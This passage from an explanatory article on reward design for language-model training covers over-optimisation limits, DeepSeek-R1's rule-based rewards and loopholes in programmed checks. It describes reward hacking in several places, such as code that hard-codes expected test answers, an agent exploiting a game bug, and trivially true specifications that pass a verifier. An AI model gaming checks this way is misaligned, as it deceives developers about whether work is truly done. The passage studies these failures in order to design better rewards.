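σ is the spread in true quality between replies, K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. If the developer has too few comparisons, allowing the language model to move further from its starting point can't raise it.

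The logarithm greatly limits the value of extra data. With ten times as many comparisons, a developer can justify raising K by only about 2.3. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the diminishing returns. They haven't tested the result with human preferences, or by training a language model instead of choosing among its replies. They cite other work in which combining several reward models, or scoring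 cautiously where the reward is uncertain, reduced over-optimisation.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to rules

By 2025, some developers had gone back to rewards computed by simple programs. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason, using a rule-based reward with two terms of equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

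A program checked maths problems by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming problems by running the model's code against a set of tests. The format term rewarded the model for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer, but no part of the reward depended on what the reasoning said.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken computing power and complicated the process. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a simple check can support long training, but it does not show what a learned reward would have achieved over the same number of steps.

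The model's reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was often hard to read, and the reward did not penalise either problem. For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward term equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Even a reward based on correct answers therefore needed the familiar repair of adding a term after a designer noticed bad behaviour.

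DeepSeek still used learned rewards for general requests, where a program can't check the answer. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. Another DeepSeek language model, rather than people, made the helpfulness comparisons. The company used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

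That final stage raised the model's score from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended replies, but only from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME. The ArenaHard gain may be inflated because DeepSeek generated the helpfulness comparisons with ArenaHard's prompt format. The reward and the test therefore probably favoured similar replies.

The approach spread quickly. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said that R1 might have inspired almost all reinforcement learning work on language models that year "one way or another".

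### Programmed checks have loopholes too

A program that checks an answer doesn't make the random errors of a neural network, but it checks only what it was written to check. Code that just lists the expected answers to ten software tests will pass them, as a general solution would. The program around the check can also have bugs. In one of the Riverraid tasks, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for staying alive without shooting. Some agents collected the reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

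Even a mathematically correct check can reward a useless answer. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a piece of code does. A verifier proves whether the code satisfies the specification. But any code satisfies a specification that consists only of "true", so a model rewarded only for passing the verifier could learn to write specifications that give no information about the code.

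Suppose the code finds the largest number in a list. A weak specification might require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. The code satisfies this, but so would an answer of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The verifier accepts the weak specification because it checks only that the specification allows everything the code does, not that it excludes everything else.

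Huang and colleagues found a weakness in the check but did not report a model that had learned to exploit it. Their example still shows why replacing a reward model with a proof doesn't guarantee a good reward.

### Scoring against a list of criteria

Rubric-based rewards combine the two approaches, because a language model applies a written list of criteria. The list can omit something important, as a hand-written reward can, and the language model can make mistakes that training exploits, as a reward model can. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses, and this concern applies to rubric-based rewards even when the criteria are clear.

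Where a program can apply the criteria, a developer can give partial credit without a language model as judge. Huang and colleagues did this for specifications. They ran the code on sample inputs, had a language model propose wrong outputs, and rewarded a specification for the share of wrong outputs it ruled out. For the largest-number example, they listed four:

| Input | Wrong output | Does the weak specification reject it? | Does a stronger one? |
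|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 (the sum) | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | 99 | No | No |

The stronger specification also requires the result to be in the list. It scores 0.75 and the weak one scores 0.25, although both pass the verifier. A specification can earn this score only if it passes the verifier, so a model can't earn it by rejecting everything.

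On a set of programs unlike those in training, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way passed the verifier 50% more often, in relative terms, than one trained to imitate examples. Its specifications also scored 26% higher for ruling out wrong outputs. The 26% figure favours the new method, because the researchers measured it with the same kind of test they used as the reward. The method also did better than reinforcement learning modelled on an earlier system that used verifier feedback. This comparison is closer because both methods learn from a reward.

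This result was measured with a checklist that a program applies, and it may not hold for one that a language model applies. RDA's advantage over Eureka in the robot experiments is closer to that case, but RDA's judge also explained its scores in writing, so scoring each part of the task may not account for the whole difference.

### When success is cheap to check

Pan and colleagues found that larger agents often exploited a flawed reward more, while Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at about the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion. Comparing these results directly would be misleading because the first study compared agents after training, while the second compared models that had moved equally far from their starting points. The reward errors also differed, since Pan and colleagues designed theirs,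 while the errors in the second study came from limited data and small reward models.

Comparisons within each study are fairer, because the researchers kept the task and the true score the same. In the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that repaired hand-written rewards matched or beat rewards learned from scratch on tasks from Pan and colleagues' benchmark. But the results are little evidence about language models or maths problems with known answers.

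The evidence suggests that the better choice depends partly on how quickly a program can check success. Comparing a number with a known answer takes almost no time, so DeepSeek could do it for millions of replies. Running tests on large software projects takes much longer, and *DeepSeek-R1* says this is why the company had not used reinforcement learning extensively for such work. The company couldn't build a reliable check for writing, so it relied on human annotation for such tasks and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

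But a check that is easy to run also has to measure the right thing. The boat's score and the average speed of traffic were easy to compute, and both led agents to do the wrong thing. The same was true of the benchmark reward that gave BIRD's humanoids high scores for unnatural gaits. Human feedback that is easy to collect has the same problem, as OpenAI found with users' ratings of GPT-4o.

A rule-based reward is therefore most attractive when a program can check success with little compute and a system can't easily pass the check without doing the job. Maths problems with a single known answer nearly meet both conditions. For open-ended writing, a learned reward may be the only practical choice, but developers need to limit how hard they optimise it.

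Careful human judgement is too slow to use as the reward for every reply, but it can help developers decide when to stop training. A team that can collect 500 careful judgements could collect 100 at each of five points in training. If people's ratings fall while the reward model's score is still rising, the team can go back to the earlier version.
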